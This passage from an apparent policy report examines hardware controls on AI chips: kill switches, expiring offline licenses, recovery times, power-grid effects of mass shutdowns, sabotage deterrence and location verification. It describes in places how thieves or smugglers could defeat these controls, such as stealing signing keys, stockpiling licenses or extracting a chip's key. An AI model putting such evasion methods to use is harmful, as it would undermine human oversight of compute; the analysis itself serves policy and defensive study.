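| The chip lacks permission or has obeyed a false stop command | The authority sends a new permission | Minutes to hours | Cloudflare's December 2025 outage, about 25 minutes |
| The firmware is damaged but the hardware is sound | Staff rewrite the firmware from a trusted copy | Days to weeks | The CrowdStrike crash, ten days to restore about 99% of machines |
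| The chip is permanently dead | The maker supplies a new one | Months, or perhaps more than a year for a very large fleet | KA-SAT's modems, which were much easier to replace |

The Cloudflare outage was short because staff could still reach the servers and reverse the change. A mistaken stop order might be about as easy to reverse. Training would take somewhat longer to recover, because thousands of chips working on one model have to restart together from the last saved copy. A company that saves a copy every hour could lose up to an hour of training on top of the outage.

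An attack would take longer to fix than a mistake. If the thieves still had the key, they could stop the chips again as soon as the authority restarted them. Engineers would first have to replace the key on every chip, which is possible only if a stopped chip can still accept a new key.

A data center with 100,000 chips, eight to a server, would need firmware rewritten on 12,500 servers. Fifty technicians working ten hours a day would finish in about 12 days if each server took half an hour. They would need 100 days if each took four hours because somebody had to open it and use special tools. If the management controllers still worked, a few people might do the whole job remotely in a day or two. In a fleet-wide failure, every data center operator would also be asking the same chip maker for help at the same time.

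Recovery would be slowest if the chips had to be replaced. At the price implied by the estimate of smuggled chips, 100,000 new ones would cost $3.6 billion to $5 billion. Operators keep some spares for ordinary breakdowns, but a data center with 100,000 chips and 2% spares could replace only 2,000 of them.

The usual wait for a new order is a poor guide to how long replacement would take, because many buyers would need new chips at once. As a rough illustration, suppose factories produce as much AI computing power in a year as the world already has. Replacing 1% of the world's stock would then take about four days of production, replacing a quarter would take three months, and replacing 80% would take almost ten months. These are minimum times, because they assume that every new chip goes to someone who lost one. In practice, other buyers would still want the chips they had ordered. Spending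 on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so factories probably have little idle capacity.

Small companies would probably wait longest for replacement chips. NVIDIA's four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-center revenue, according to Epoch AI, so it would have a strong reason to serve them first. The new chips would also be as vulnerable as the old ones until the maker fixed whatever had gone wrong.

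### How many chips could stop together?

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Google has about a quarter of the world's total and relies heavily on chips of its own design, as Network World's *Google owns the most AI compute, and it built it its way* (2026) reports. A fault limited to NVIDIA's chips would therefore spare most of Google's computing. If Google's own chips provide four-fifths of its computing power, or about 20% of the world's total, the fault could stop at most about 80% of the world's AI computing. The true figure would be lower because Amazon, AMD and Huawei also make AI chips.

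These shares matter because customers who lose their chips will look for others.

| Who loses their chips | Share of AI computing lost | Work the remaining chips would need to do, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| A small cloud company | 1% | 1.01 times as much |
| Google | About 25% | 1.3 times as much |
| All five of the largest owners | 71% | 3.4 times as much |
| Everyone with NVIDIA chips | At most about 80% | 5 times as much |

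The rest of the industry could easily absorb the loss of a small cloud company. It might even cope with the loss of Google's chips if companies paused training and research to free up chips for paying customers. But it could not replace five times as much capacity.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Google and Amazon. Because Google and Amazon design their own chips, Anthropic might keep more of its service running than OpenAI if NVIDIA's chips failed, but an outage at Google or Amazon would be worse for Anthropic. The leading AI companies use less than half of the world's AI computing, so a shutdown would also stop a great deal of work at other firms.

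A law that applied only to exported chips would expose much less computing to a shutdown. The five largest owners are all American, and many of their chips are presumably in the United States, so a shutdown would not affect those. It could still stop a large share of the AI computing in a country that buys all its AI chips from NVIDIA.

### Would scanners and radar stop working?

The GPU uses listed in NVIDIA's warning go well beyond data centers. Huizenga's amendment in the U.S. House of Representatives excludes chips "not designed or marketed for use in a data center" and requires the Secretary of Commerce to keep updating the definition so that the rules cover only data-center products. Because the test is what the maker designed the chip for, a scanner with a data-center GPU might be covered.

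| Use on NVIDIA's list | Would its own chip be covered? | What a data-center shutdown could still do |
|---|---|---|
| CT and MRI scanners | Probably not | Delay any analysis that the hospital sends to a cloud service |
| Air-traffic radar | Probably not | Little, unless controllers rely on software in a data center |
| Self-driving cars | No | Interrupt remote support and the training of new versions |
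| City traffic management | Only if it runs on data-center chips | Remove central coordination of the signals |
| Supercomputers | Yes, if exported | Stop them |
| Casino machines and game consoles | No | Interrupt some online features |

For hospitals, the more realistic danger is indirect. If the software that marks suspicious scans went down, a scanner might still take pictures, but a doctor would have to look at all of them. A hospital could manage this for an afternoon, but one that had cut its radiology staff because the software worked so well would be in trouble after a month. The list will also describe the risk more accurately as more of this equipment comes to depend on AI in data centers.

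### What would happen to the power grid?

A shutdown could also affect people who never use AI, because data centers consume so much electricity. Power plants have to produce almost exactly as much power as customers use. If many data centers suddenly stop drawing power, the plants briefly produce too much, and the grid's frequency rises above its normal 60 hertz (Hz), or cycles per second. Voltage also rises, because less power is flowing through the lines.

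On July 10, 2024, a lightning protection device failed on a high-voltage line in northern Virginia, which has one of the world's largest concentrations of data centers. The line's automatic equipment kept trying to reconnect it, causing six short circuits in 82 seconds, each lasting less than a tenth of a second. About 1,500 megawatts (MW) of data-center demand dropped off the grid, according to *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions* from the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which writes reliability standards for the power grid.

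The data centers had disconnected themselves rather than being cut off by the utility. Many had a rule that switched them to backup power after three voltage disturbances within a minute and kept them there until somebody switched them back by hand. When the third disturbance came, about 1,260 MW left the grid together and stayed off for hours. The failure was correlated because many owners had separately chosen the same sensible safety setting.

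The frequency reached 60.047 Hz and returned to normal in about four minutes, while operators switched off some equipment to bring the voltage down. Data Center Dynamics' *Virginia narrowly avoided power cuts* put the number of data centers at 60. Its headline is more alarming than NERC's conclusion that neither the frequency nor the voltage reached a dangerous level.

A larger event followed on July 22, 2026, when a conductor pulled loose on another line in the same region. Data centers drawing nearly 3,000 MW switched to backup power. This raised the grid's voltage, which caused more data centers to switch. *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event* (Wharton, 2026), a presentation by a PJM engineer, puts the total at about 3,800 MW. The grid's frequency reached 60.092 Hz. PJM, which runs the grid in Virginia and much of the eastern United States, restored the balance between supply and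 demand within nine minutes, and the data centers returned to grid power within half an hour.

In both events the computers kept running on batteries and generators. Disabling the chips would stop the computers, but demand on the grid would fall suddenly in much the same way. The fall would be somewhat smaller than the data centers' full consumption, since idle chips and cooling equipment still use power. The rise in voltage might then cause unrelated data centers to switch to their generators, as it did in 2026, so a shutdown aimed at AI chips could also disturb ordinary websites and businesses.

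The Decoder puts the power demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10,000 MW at the start of 2026. The chips are spread across many separate grids, so no grid would lose all of that demand at once. If one did, and its frequency rose in proportion to the two Virginia events, the rise would be roughly 0.24 to 0.31 Hz, at least five times the rise in 2024. This is a crude estimate, and we cannot tell from the two events whether the grid would cope. The exposure is growing quickly. PJM (2026) already serves about 10,000 MW of large computing sites and expects to add up to 30,000 MW by 2030, though only part of that demand comes from AI chips.

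Grid authorities have started to respond. In May 2026, NERC issued a high-level alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), asking grid companies to take seven actions, including studying what would happen if many data centers dropped off together and setting up direct communication with the people who run them. Companies had to report their progress but face no penalty for not acting. They need to prepare in advance because, according to NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026), sudden reductions happen within seconds and leave little or no time to react.

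On July 16, six days before the larger event, federal regulators ordered NERC to write enforceable standards by the end of the year. The draft covers computing sites of 50 MW or more, according to *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* (Walton, 2026). NERC and PJM both submitted proposals in November, according to *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements* (Patel, 2026). NERC's first standards will not require data centers to stay connected through brief disturbances, and PJM expects that requirement to follow in 2027. PJM has asked for its own version to start in January.

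Rules requiring data centers to tolerate voltage swings would make it less likely that a shutdown causes unaffected data centers to disconnect too, though they would not stop anyone from disabling chips. Planners would still need to study a shutdown separately, because they usually plan for a fault in one place, such as a broken line, whereas a stop command could remove demand across several regions at once.

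Restarting the chips could also strain the grid. After the 2024 event, NERC warned that operators might struggle if large amounts of demand returned too fast. An authority that had stopped chips by mistake would want to restore permission to everyone immediately, but it should probably call the grid operators first and then restart the chips in groups, even though that would lengthen the outage.

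### Who would want to do this?

An attacker's aim would affect how long the chips stayed off. Criminals seeking a ransom would probably prefer a shutdown they could reverse, so that they could offer to restore the chips in return for payment. A government at war might prefer to destroy the chips, or to time the shutdown for an invasion, as Russia did with its attack on the KA-SAT satellite network.

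Governments could also have a motive in peacetime. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, argues that any great power would threaten to sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let the rival turn a lead in AI into permanent dominance. If each side knew this, both might hold back from the most dangerous projects. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defended the argument later that year in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*.

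Sabotage could start with cyberattacks and escalate to the destruction of data centers or chip factories, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). The paper cites precedents including the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program. A stolen kill switch would be attractive for such sabotage because it could stop an AI project without a missile and perhaps without killing anyone.

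Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, doubt that the comparison with nuclear weapons holds. Everyone can recognize a nuclear launch, but AI improves gradually, and it is unclear which step should provoke an attack. A government might also hide its project, or rebuild it after the sabotage. A threat of sabotage may not be believable, since the United States said in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A commenter defending the paper they criticize proposes a clear line at thousands of AI systems doing AI research by themselves, and expects this to take months and to be noticeable from outside.

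A fleet-wide kill switch would weaken one of these objections, because sabotage would be more likely to succeed if one key could stop most of a rival's chips. But a stolen key makes a poor deterrent, because a government would have to reveal that it had the key, which would prompt its rival to replace it. The government would do better to keep the theft secret and save the key for a war.

The defense of the paper also includes the claim that states should preserve each other's ability to disrupt AI projects. If so, a way to stop everyone's chips could help keep the peace, though NVIDIA sees it simply as a flaw.

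If a single attack stopped every NVIDIA chip, American companies would lose far more than Chinese ones. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies own only about 5% of the world's AI computing, less than any one of the largest American owners. China would therefore have more to gain from an indiscriminate shutdown than the United States, unless the shutdown function existed only on exported chips.

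## Would expiring licenses remove the risk?

Expiring licenses avoid the main danger of a kill switch, because someone who stole the key could let chips run but could not order them to stop. CNAS compared such licenses to product keys for paid software, except that the manufacturer or a regulator would have to keep renewing them.

Researchers call the idea offline licensing because a license is a small file that can reach a chip without an internet connection. James Petrie has published two designs, one in 2024 that uses firmware and one in 2025 that needs new circuits. Both rely on expiry because an "off" signal may never reach a hidden or shielded chip.

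### The firmware design

Petrie kept the 2024 design as simple as possible so that it might work on chips already sold. Each license is a small file that states how many clock cycles it allows (a clock cycle is one tick of the chip's internal clock), which chip it is for, and its own ID number. The regulator signs the file, and the chip's firmware contains the public key needed to check the signature. After secure boot, the chip works through these steps:

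1. It looks in its memory for a license it has not used yet.
2. It checks the signature, the chip ID and the license number, which must be higher than that of any license it has used before. It also checks that the allowance is reasonable, so a negative number would fail.
3. If no license passes, it reports an error and does no computing until it receives a good one.
4. If a license passes, it records the license's number and adds the allowance to a meter.
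5. The meter falls as the clock ticks. At zero the chip halts and goes back to the first step.

The chip ID stops an owner from running a thousand chips on one license, and the license number stops the owner from reusing a license. Petrie's example license allows 10^15 clock cycles, which would last just under a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

The chip has to record used license numbers somewhere the owner cannot alter. Petrie suggests memory made of tiny fuses that can each blow only once, the kind that already stores the minimum firmware version. He guesses that a chip might have tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each license uses up one bit and a chip has 100 to spare, it can accept a new license only about every 18 days over a five-year life. Renewing every two days would take more than 900 bits.

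As an alternative, Petrie suggests that the chip could create a request containing random data, which the regulator would sign and return. The chip would not need to keep a record of old licenses, because an old reply would not match a new request.

Petrie does not settle who should issue the licenses but thinks the chip makers probably should not, since they might avoid refusing a customer for fear of bad publicity. The makers could still distribute licenses from their existing servers. Renewal would then depend on two organizations working properly, although the owner of an isolated data center could email a list of chip IDs to the regulator.

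Owners would also have to install firmware that restricts their own chips. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of keeping the warranty or of favorable treatment for future purchases if the law could not compel them to install it. Once they installed it, rollback protection would stop them from restoring their old firmware, even if the licensing system turned out to be faulty.

### The design with thousands of blocks

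Firmware runs on a few parts of the chip, so a skilled attacker with physical access might defeat a firmware license check by tampering with one of them. Petrie's 2025 design spreads the check across thousands of small circuits called security blocks, which control operations such as addition or sending data left or right. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of an H100's transistors.

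Each block works independently:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's allowance is zero and its part of the chip does not work.
2. The block generates a random 128-bit number, which the chip sends to the authorizer, probably through the owner.
3. The authorizer signs a license that is valid only for that number and sends it back.
4. The block checks the signature and adds a fixed amount to its allowance.
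5. The allowance falls by one with each operation. At zero the block stops again.

The block checks signatures with a public key that the factory builds permanently into the circuit. Petrie prefers this because nobody can then misconfigure the key, by accident or on purpose. The drawback is that nobody can replace it. In the firmware design, the chip maker could send out an update with a new public key for the regulator. In the 2025 design, chips would always have to rely on the keys they left the factory with.

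Thousands of blocks make a chip harder to tamper with but more vulnerable to ordinary faults, since nearly all the blocks must work for the chip to run. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance per year of shutting down by mistake, about 1% of chips with 10,000 blocks would fail each year. Operators could treat those failures as normal breakdowns. A design flaw that affected the same block in every chip would be much worse. Petrie proposes mixing several types of block in one chip, including some that use no cryptography, so that one weakness could not unlock the whole chip, though each added type is another design whose flaw might stop the chip. Petrie accepts that flawed blocks could interrupt lawful use, but expects chip makers' existing methods for checking circuits to reduce this risk.

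The issuer would have to produce licenses constantly. To estimate the odds of two random numbers matching, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licenses per block per day. That comes to two billion licenses a day, or about 23,000 every second. An issuer might be able to reduce the number of signatures by signing many requests together, but it would still have to run an online service that every chip depended on, rather than keep its signing key offline and use it once a month.

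### What would a thief gain?

If an issuer's key were stolen, smugglers could license their own chips, and an emergency halt would fail because operators could buy or copy permission to keep running. But the theft would not shut down anyone's data center, because in both designs a valid license can only add to the allowance.

In the firmware design, a chip that accepts a license with a very high number will reject later licenses with lower numbers. An issuer that used such a number by mistake would have to number its next licenses higher still. Expiring licenses also leave the maker's firmware key as dangerous as before.

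To stop a whole fleet through the licensing system, an attacker would have to block license renewal. The table lists the main ways this could happen and the countermeasures Petrie proposes.

| What goes wrong | What happens to the chips | Proposed countermeasures |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody steals the key | They run without the authority's consent | Require several parties to sign, keep keys in tamper-resistant devices, and use different keys for different batches of chips |
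| Somebody destroys every copy of the key | They stop for good as their allowances run out | Keep encrypted backups in different places, in tamper-resistant devices and guarded buildings |
| Somebody cuts communications | They stop as their allowances run out and restart when contact returns | Issue licenses that last for days, and have satellite links or couriers ready |
| Somebody captures or pressures the issuer | They stop if it does not renew | Require several independent parties to approve, though Petrie leaves the question of who decides outside the 2025 design |

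Backups make the key less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance per year of being destroyed and a 1% chance of being stolen, all independent. With one copy, the chance of losing the key forever is 1% a year. With five, it falls to one in ten billion, but the chance that a thief gets at least one copy rises to about 5%. Encryption would make a stolen backup less useful. More copies are probably the right choice for anyone mainly worried about a mass shutdown, because the chips keep running if the license key is stolen.

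A thief who copied the key and then destroyed the issuer's copies would be in a much stronger position, because only the thief could then provide the licenses the chips need. This would resemble a ransomware attack, in which criminals encrypt a company's files and demand payment to unlock them. The issuer could defeat the scheme with an offline backup of the key, if the backup still worked.

Disabling chips by cutting communications would be harder to sustain, because licenses are small enough to deliver by hand. Petrie estimates that each chip would send out about 10 kilobytes of random numbers. The requests from a data center with 100,000 chips would total about one gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) also describes delivering firmware licenses on a physical drive to chips with no network connection. A few dozen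 couriers could keep the largest data centers running, but reaching thousands of small ones would take longer, and someone would have to plan the system beforehand.

The hardest problem to solve with engineering is that somebody could capture or pressure the license issuer. Unlike a kill switch, a licensing system can also stop chips without anyone acting, because licenses expire unless somebody renews them. A budget dispute, a strike or a court order could interrupt renewals even if nobody intended to harm data centers. The US government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 lasted 43 days. An agency would presumably exempt the staff who renew chip licenses, but a law would need to say so.

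If a government threatens to cut off chips, expiring licenses give the owners more time to respond than a kill switch would. Chips with three weeks left on their licenses keep running for three weeks, so their owners can negotiate, go to court or move their work elsewhere. But China's objection to an American kill switch would also apply to an American license issuer.

### How long could chips run without the issuer?

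Suppose that licenses last 30 days and the issuer suddenly stops working. How many chips stop depends on how early they normally renew.

If licenses last 30 days, chips renew only at expiry, and the expiry dates are spread evenly, one-thirtieth of the licenses run out each day. A three-day failure at the issuer therefore stops 10% of the chips. If chips renew when they have 15 days left, every chip has between 15 and 30 days remaining when the issuer fails, so none stop before day 15 and all have stopped by day 30. If chips top up to a full 30 days every day, none stop until about day 29, and then they all stop within a day.

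| When chips renew | Time left when the issuer fails | Stopped after 3 days | After 15 days | After 20 days | After 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At expiry, on staggered dates | 0 to 30 days | 10% | 50% | 67% | 100% |
| With 15 days left | 15 to 30 days | None | None | 33% | 100% |
| Every day | 29 to 30 days | None | None | None | 100% |

Daily renewal is best for owners because it keeps at least as many chips running as the other schedules at every point before day 30. Renewing at expiry is worse than the 10% suggests. If expiry dates are staggered chip by chip, a data center loses about 3% of its chips on the first day, and a large training run may stop if any of its chips do. Licensed spares equal to 2% of the chips would run out in 14 hours. Staggering the dates by data center would avoid these partial losses, but one data center in ten would lose all its chips within three days.

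Daily renewal makes the shutdown more sudden. If every chip renewed at midnight, all the licenses would expire at about the same time on the last day, and power demand would drop as sharply as after a stop command. Spreading renewals through the day would spread the shutdown over 24 hours. There would also be four weeks of warning, which should be enough time to notify grid operators.

The owner could stretch this period in the 2025 design, because a block uses up its allowance only when it does work. If a data center learned that the issuer was down, it could pause research and keep serving customers. An allowance for 30 days of full use would last 60 days at half use. The firmware design counts clock cycles, so reducing use would help less unless the owner could slow the clock.

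The same arithmetic applies when a regulator deliberately stops renewing licenses, because chips cannot distinguish a deliberate halt from an issuer's failure. With daily renewal, the chips would keep running for 29 days, so a laboratory three weeks from finishing a dangerous model could finish it. This is a serious weakness for proposals such as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), which proposes using licensing to help pause large training runs around the world.

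The regulator could issue two-day licenses instead. A halt would then take effect within two days, but lawful chips would also stop within two days if an accident prevented renewals and the issuer could not fix it in time. CrowdStrike's customers took ten days to restore about 99% of their computers, and the attacks on Viasat's network continued for weeks. An issuer facing a similar disruption would need licenses that lasted at least several weeks to keep lawful chips running, and a halt could then take that long too.

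A regulator might give different owners licenses of different lengths. O'Gara and colleagues suggest using licenses for exports to countries where the risk of theft or smuggling is high. Chips there could have short licenses while trusted companies at home had long ones, so if the issuer failed, only the exported chips would stop at first. This suits export controls but not an emergency halt, since the trusted companies are the ones most likely to be building the most advanced AI.

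### Losing power while the issuer is down

A long allowance helps only chips that stay switched on. In the 2025 design, a chip that loses power loses its entire allowance, even if it had 29 days left. Normally it would get a new license within minutes, but if the issuer is also unavailable, the chip cannot restart.

The reset makes cheating harder. Petrie explains that keeping an unused allowance through a power cut would require memory that the chip can rewrite but the owner cannot. Otherwise, the owner could copy the balance, use up the allowance and then restore the saved balance. The reset also works well against smugglers, because they have to unplug a chip to ship it abroad, and it would arrive with no allowance left.

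Brief disturbances on the power grid, like those in Virginia, would rarely cause trouble, since data centers have batteries and generators. A fire, a failed cooling system or a long blackout would be more likely to. So would routine work, because staff restart servers to repair them and install updates. If 1% of chips restarted each day and the license issuer failed for ten days, almost 10% of chips would stop, while the rest still had weeks left on their licenses. Owners would probably respond by postponing restarts, including those needed to fix security flaws.

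NVIDIA's licenses for GPUs shared between virtual machines have a similar weakness. According to NVIDIA's *Licensing*, when the license server is down, a machine doing AI work that already has a license can normally run at full speed for seven days, but one that has just restarted slows to an idle level after 20 minutes. Owners therefore have a strong reason not to restart anything during an outage.

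In the firmware design, spare licenses would solve much of this problem. Petrie recommends storing several on each chip so that the chip can start a new one after a restart without contacting anyone. The unused part of the old license would be lost, but the chip would keep working.

However, an owner could collect spares to defy a halt. A company that had saved twelve 30-day licenses could run for about a year after the regulator stopped issuing them. Petrie calls this stockpiling and suggests that chips prove through attestation that they have used their old licenses before they receive more. A regulator could then limit each chip to one or two spares. Those spares would still give a smuggler or a defiant laboratory as much extra time as they give a hospital during a blackout.

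Licenses are harder to stockpile in the 2025 design because the issuer cannot sign a reply to a random number that the block has not generated yet. Petrie also describes a type of block that counts its licenses instead of using random numbers. Its next request would be predictable, so the issuer could probably sign a short restart license in advance. A one-week license would give most operators time to find another way to get their licenses, while limiting a smuggler to a week of use.

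Restarting everything after a long failure would also take time. By Petrie's figures, issuing one license to each of a million stopped chips would require a billion signatures. At its usual rate of 23,000 a second, an issuer would need 12 hours. To restart the chips faster, it would need a lot of spare capacity that it would rarely use.

### When expiry dates have gone wrong

Expiry has caused mass failures before, without any attacker or faulty command. On December 6, 2018, mobile networks in several countries lost data service. O2's network in Britain, which served about 32 million people, was not fully back until the next morning. SoftBank's network in Japan was down for more than four hours. Ericsson, which had supplied equipment to both companies, said the main cause was an expired certificate in two versions of its software. A certificate is a signed file used to verify a key, and it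 usually has an end date.

The two companies had separate networks on different continents, but their software contained the same date, so both could fail without anything spreading from one network to the other. SoftBank recovered by returning to an older version of the software. Rollback protection might prevent an AI chip from doing the same.

In March 2025, Google's second-generation Chromecast, a device for playing internet video on a television, and its Chromecast Audio stopped working for many owners. Outside researchers traced the failure to a certificate that had expired after ten years. Google sent a correction within days, but it warned owners not to factory-reset their devices in the meantime. Devices that had already been reset were harder to repair. Expiring licenses could cause a similar problem, since restarting a machine is the first thing many people try when it stops working.

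Petrie's blocks check a license against a public key with no end date, so the key would not expire as Ericsson's certificate did. But the servers that handle the licenses would probably identify themselves with ordinary certificates, which do expire.

Counters can fail too. In November 2019, the server maker HPE warned that some of its solid-state drives would stop working after 32,768 hours of operation, or about three years and nine months, and that neither the drives nor their data could be recovered afterward. The number is two to the fifteenth power, which suggests that the firmware's hour counter was too small. HPE offered corrected firmware and warned that drives put into service together would probably fail almost simultaneously. Companies often store data on several drives so that it survives the loss of one, but that does not help if the others fail within the same hour.

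Chip licenses would depend heavily on counters. The firmware design counts clock cycles and license numbers, and the 2025 design counts operations in thousands of places on every chip. Petrie's example allowance of 10^15 cycles would need a counter of at least 50 bits. Engineers can easily build one, but they could also have built a larger counter for HPE's drives. Chips in a data center usually start work together and run at similar speeds, so they might all reach a number that triggers a counter fault at about the same time.

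### Microsoft's certificates in 2026

Microsoft has recently had to replace certificates on far more machines. Secure Boot on Windows computers relies on certificates that Microsoft issued in 2011, which began to expire in June 2026. According to Microsoft's *Windows Secure Boot certificate expiration and CA updates*, each computer keeps one list of certificates and software it accepts at startup and another of those it rejects. Microsoft has been installing new certificates dated 2023, mostly through automatic updates, although some computers also need new firmware from their makers.

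Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026) explains that a computer missing the deadline would still start and run normally. It would receive ordinary Windows updates but no new protections for the early part of the startup process. At the end of October, WindowsForum's *How to Check and Update Secure Boot Certificates in Windows 10* (2026) described the effects on users the same way.

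In July 2026, weeks after the first certificates expired, Microsoft blocked the replacement update on some computers because it was failing there (Collins, 2026, *Watch out Windows users, a Secure Boot update has been blocked*). Older computers whose makers no longer provided updates might never be able to install the new certificate. If Windows had required a current certificate to start, those computers would have stopped working, even though Microsoft had known the expiry date for 15 years.

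Microsoft could let machines keep running after expiry because it wanted to protect their owners, not control them. An AI chip that kept working normally after its license expired would be useless for enforcement, so regulators could not fully copy this safeguard.

The next deadline is a closer parallel to losing a license issuer. According to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027*, some of the certificates that computers use to recognize the genuine update servers will expire on May 17 and June 19, 2027. Most computers will get the replacements through normal monthly updates, but some versions of Windows need action from their administrators. A computer that misses the change could lose its connection to the update service that would have delivered the replacements. Chip licensing would need a renewal method that did not itself depend on something about to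 expire.

### Slowing chips instead of stopping them

An expired license does not have to stop a chip completely. The RAND design that Ansari summarizes would leave a GPU at 1% of its performance, enough to install firmware or load a new license but not to serve customers.

Enforcement would be only slightly weaker. If all 140,000 chips that smugglers reportedly took to China in 2024 ran at 1% of full speed, they would do the work of 1,400 chips. A training run that takes 30 days at full speed would take more than eight years.

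Keeping ordinary services running would require a much higher fallback, which would weaken enforcement. With a 10% fallback, the smuggled chips would match 14,000 unrestricted ones, enough for a serious AI project. At 50%, a smuggler could make up the difference by buying twice as many chips. A 1% fallback therefore mainly makes repair easier, and a regulator would need a different safeguard to protect hospitals or banks during an issuer failure.

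One option is a grace period before the slowdown. The seven days in NVIDIA's system are a default, which customers who run their own license server can change. NVIDIA also lets those customers keep the server disconnected from NVIDIA's systems and load licenses by hand. Full performance returns as soon as a machine gets a valid license. But a grace period has the same effect as a longer license: seven days at full speed protect an owner from a week-long failure but also delay an intended halt by a week.

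RAND also cites Intel's On Demand program as a commercial precedent, but that precedent now looks weaker. Intel archived the program's public software in November 2025, and the program probably never became popular, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial software defined silicon initiative*. Customers disliked paying again to unlock circuits already inside the processors they had bought. NVIDIA's licenses are the better example of a system in use, although they protect the company's revenue and do not have to withstand attempts by a government or a well-funded smuggler to bypass them.

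A chip could also require a license only for certain kinds of work. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), by Petrie and three coauthors, discusses time-limited licenses for very large training runs, which a developer would receive after passing an audit. The paper describes requiring a license for all work as effectively a remote off-switch, and suggests softening it by always allowing a basic set of safe actions. If the issuer failed, new training runs could then be delayed while chatbots, medical software and other existing services kept running.

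That would remove much of the danger to the public, but the chip would have to detect what its owner is using it for, which Petrie's firmware design does not do. One possible test is whether thousands of chips are exchanging data quickly, as they do in most large training runs. However, Ansari reports that startups have trained models with up to 10 billion adjustable values on computers spread across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Software that identifies AI training from power use and network traffic has reached 95% accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work.

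Selective licensing would also depend on hardware that a determined owner could attack. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes the security features of current and next-generation AI chips as unlikely to be robust, partly because chipmakers have not had leading outside experts try to break them. If the security proved flawed, millions of chips could need replacing. Until the hardware improves, smugglers with enough money might get around license expiry, while lawful owners would still lose the use of their chips if the issuer failed.

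The same paper mentions a version of offline licensing in which the verifier has "visibility but not veto power". An outside body would see that a chip had requested a license but could not refuse it. This would prevent a government from using renewals as a threat. But a broken server would still stop any chip that needed a reply to keep running. To avoid that, the designers would have to let the chip continue without a reply, and the license would then be little more than a report that the chip had requested one.

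## Do designs that only verify remove the risk?

If nobody can refuse to grant a license, licensing is close to plain reporting, which is all some supporters of chip controls want. A verification-only design removes the most direct way to shut down a fleet, but work could still stop if the reporting software failed or if people acted on a wrong report.

### Measuring distance with a signal

The best-known method estimates a chip's location from how quickly it replies to a message. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains it with a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. A trusted computer at a known location, called a landmark server, contacts the chip, which proves its identity in its reply. The check has four steps:

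1. The server sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and checks the signature.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km a second, so in one millisecond it can travel 100 km and back. A chip that replies in 3 milliseconds is therefore at most 300 km away. The nearest part of China is more than 1,500 km from Kuala Lumpur, so a chip in China would need at least 15 milliseconds to reply to a server there.

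An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but can't make it seem nearer. Because the number is random, the owner can't record the reply in advance. The signature also stops a smuggler from using an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer for a chip in China. That computer wouldn't have the chip's key, so it would have to forward the number to China, which would delay the reply.

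Real signals take longer than light in a straight fiber. Suppose a chip is 40 km from the server. Light would need 0.4 milliseconds for the round trip, but winding cables and network equipment add another 0.5, so the server can conclude only that the chip is within 90 km. Any unpredictable delay while the chip produces its signature also widens this range. Using several servers narrows the possible area, because the chip must be within range of all of them. According to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, fewer than 500 landmark servers could give good accuracy worldwide.

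### How well does it work?

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund reports that working prototypes exist on H100 chips and puts the method's accuracy at about 50 miles. CSET estimates about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Either is accurate enough to tell Malaysia from China, but neither could determine whether a chip 15 miles from the Chinese border is inside China.

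Google already tracks the location of AI chips in its own data centers for security, two people with knowledge of its operations told Reuters. That shows tracking is practical for an owner who wants it to work, but a smuggler would try to defeat it.

Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key. A smuggler could then fool location verification by leaving the key on a computer in Malaysia and shipping the chip to China. They propose identifying each GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead. Their method recognized GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests, and a regulator would need it to work on millions of chips.

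This weakness matters for enforcement but adds hardly any risk of correlated failure. A thief with one chip's key can make that chip seem to be somewhere else, but cannot stop it or any other chip.

Estimates of the cost of location verification have become more cautious. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a paper from the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimated that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. CSET describes the cost as "feasible but non-trivial" and thinks the method's shortcomings have received too little attention.

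According to an article in Tech Policy Press, a chip's location may not be very useful without context. A GPU in Singapore might be serving an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China, and a delay check would give the same result in both cases.

### Attestation and inspections

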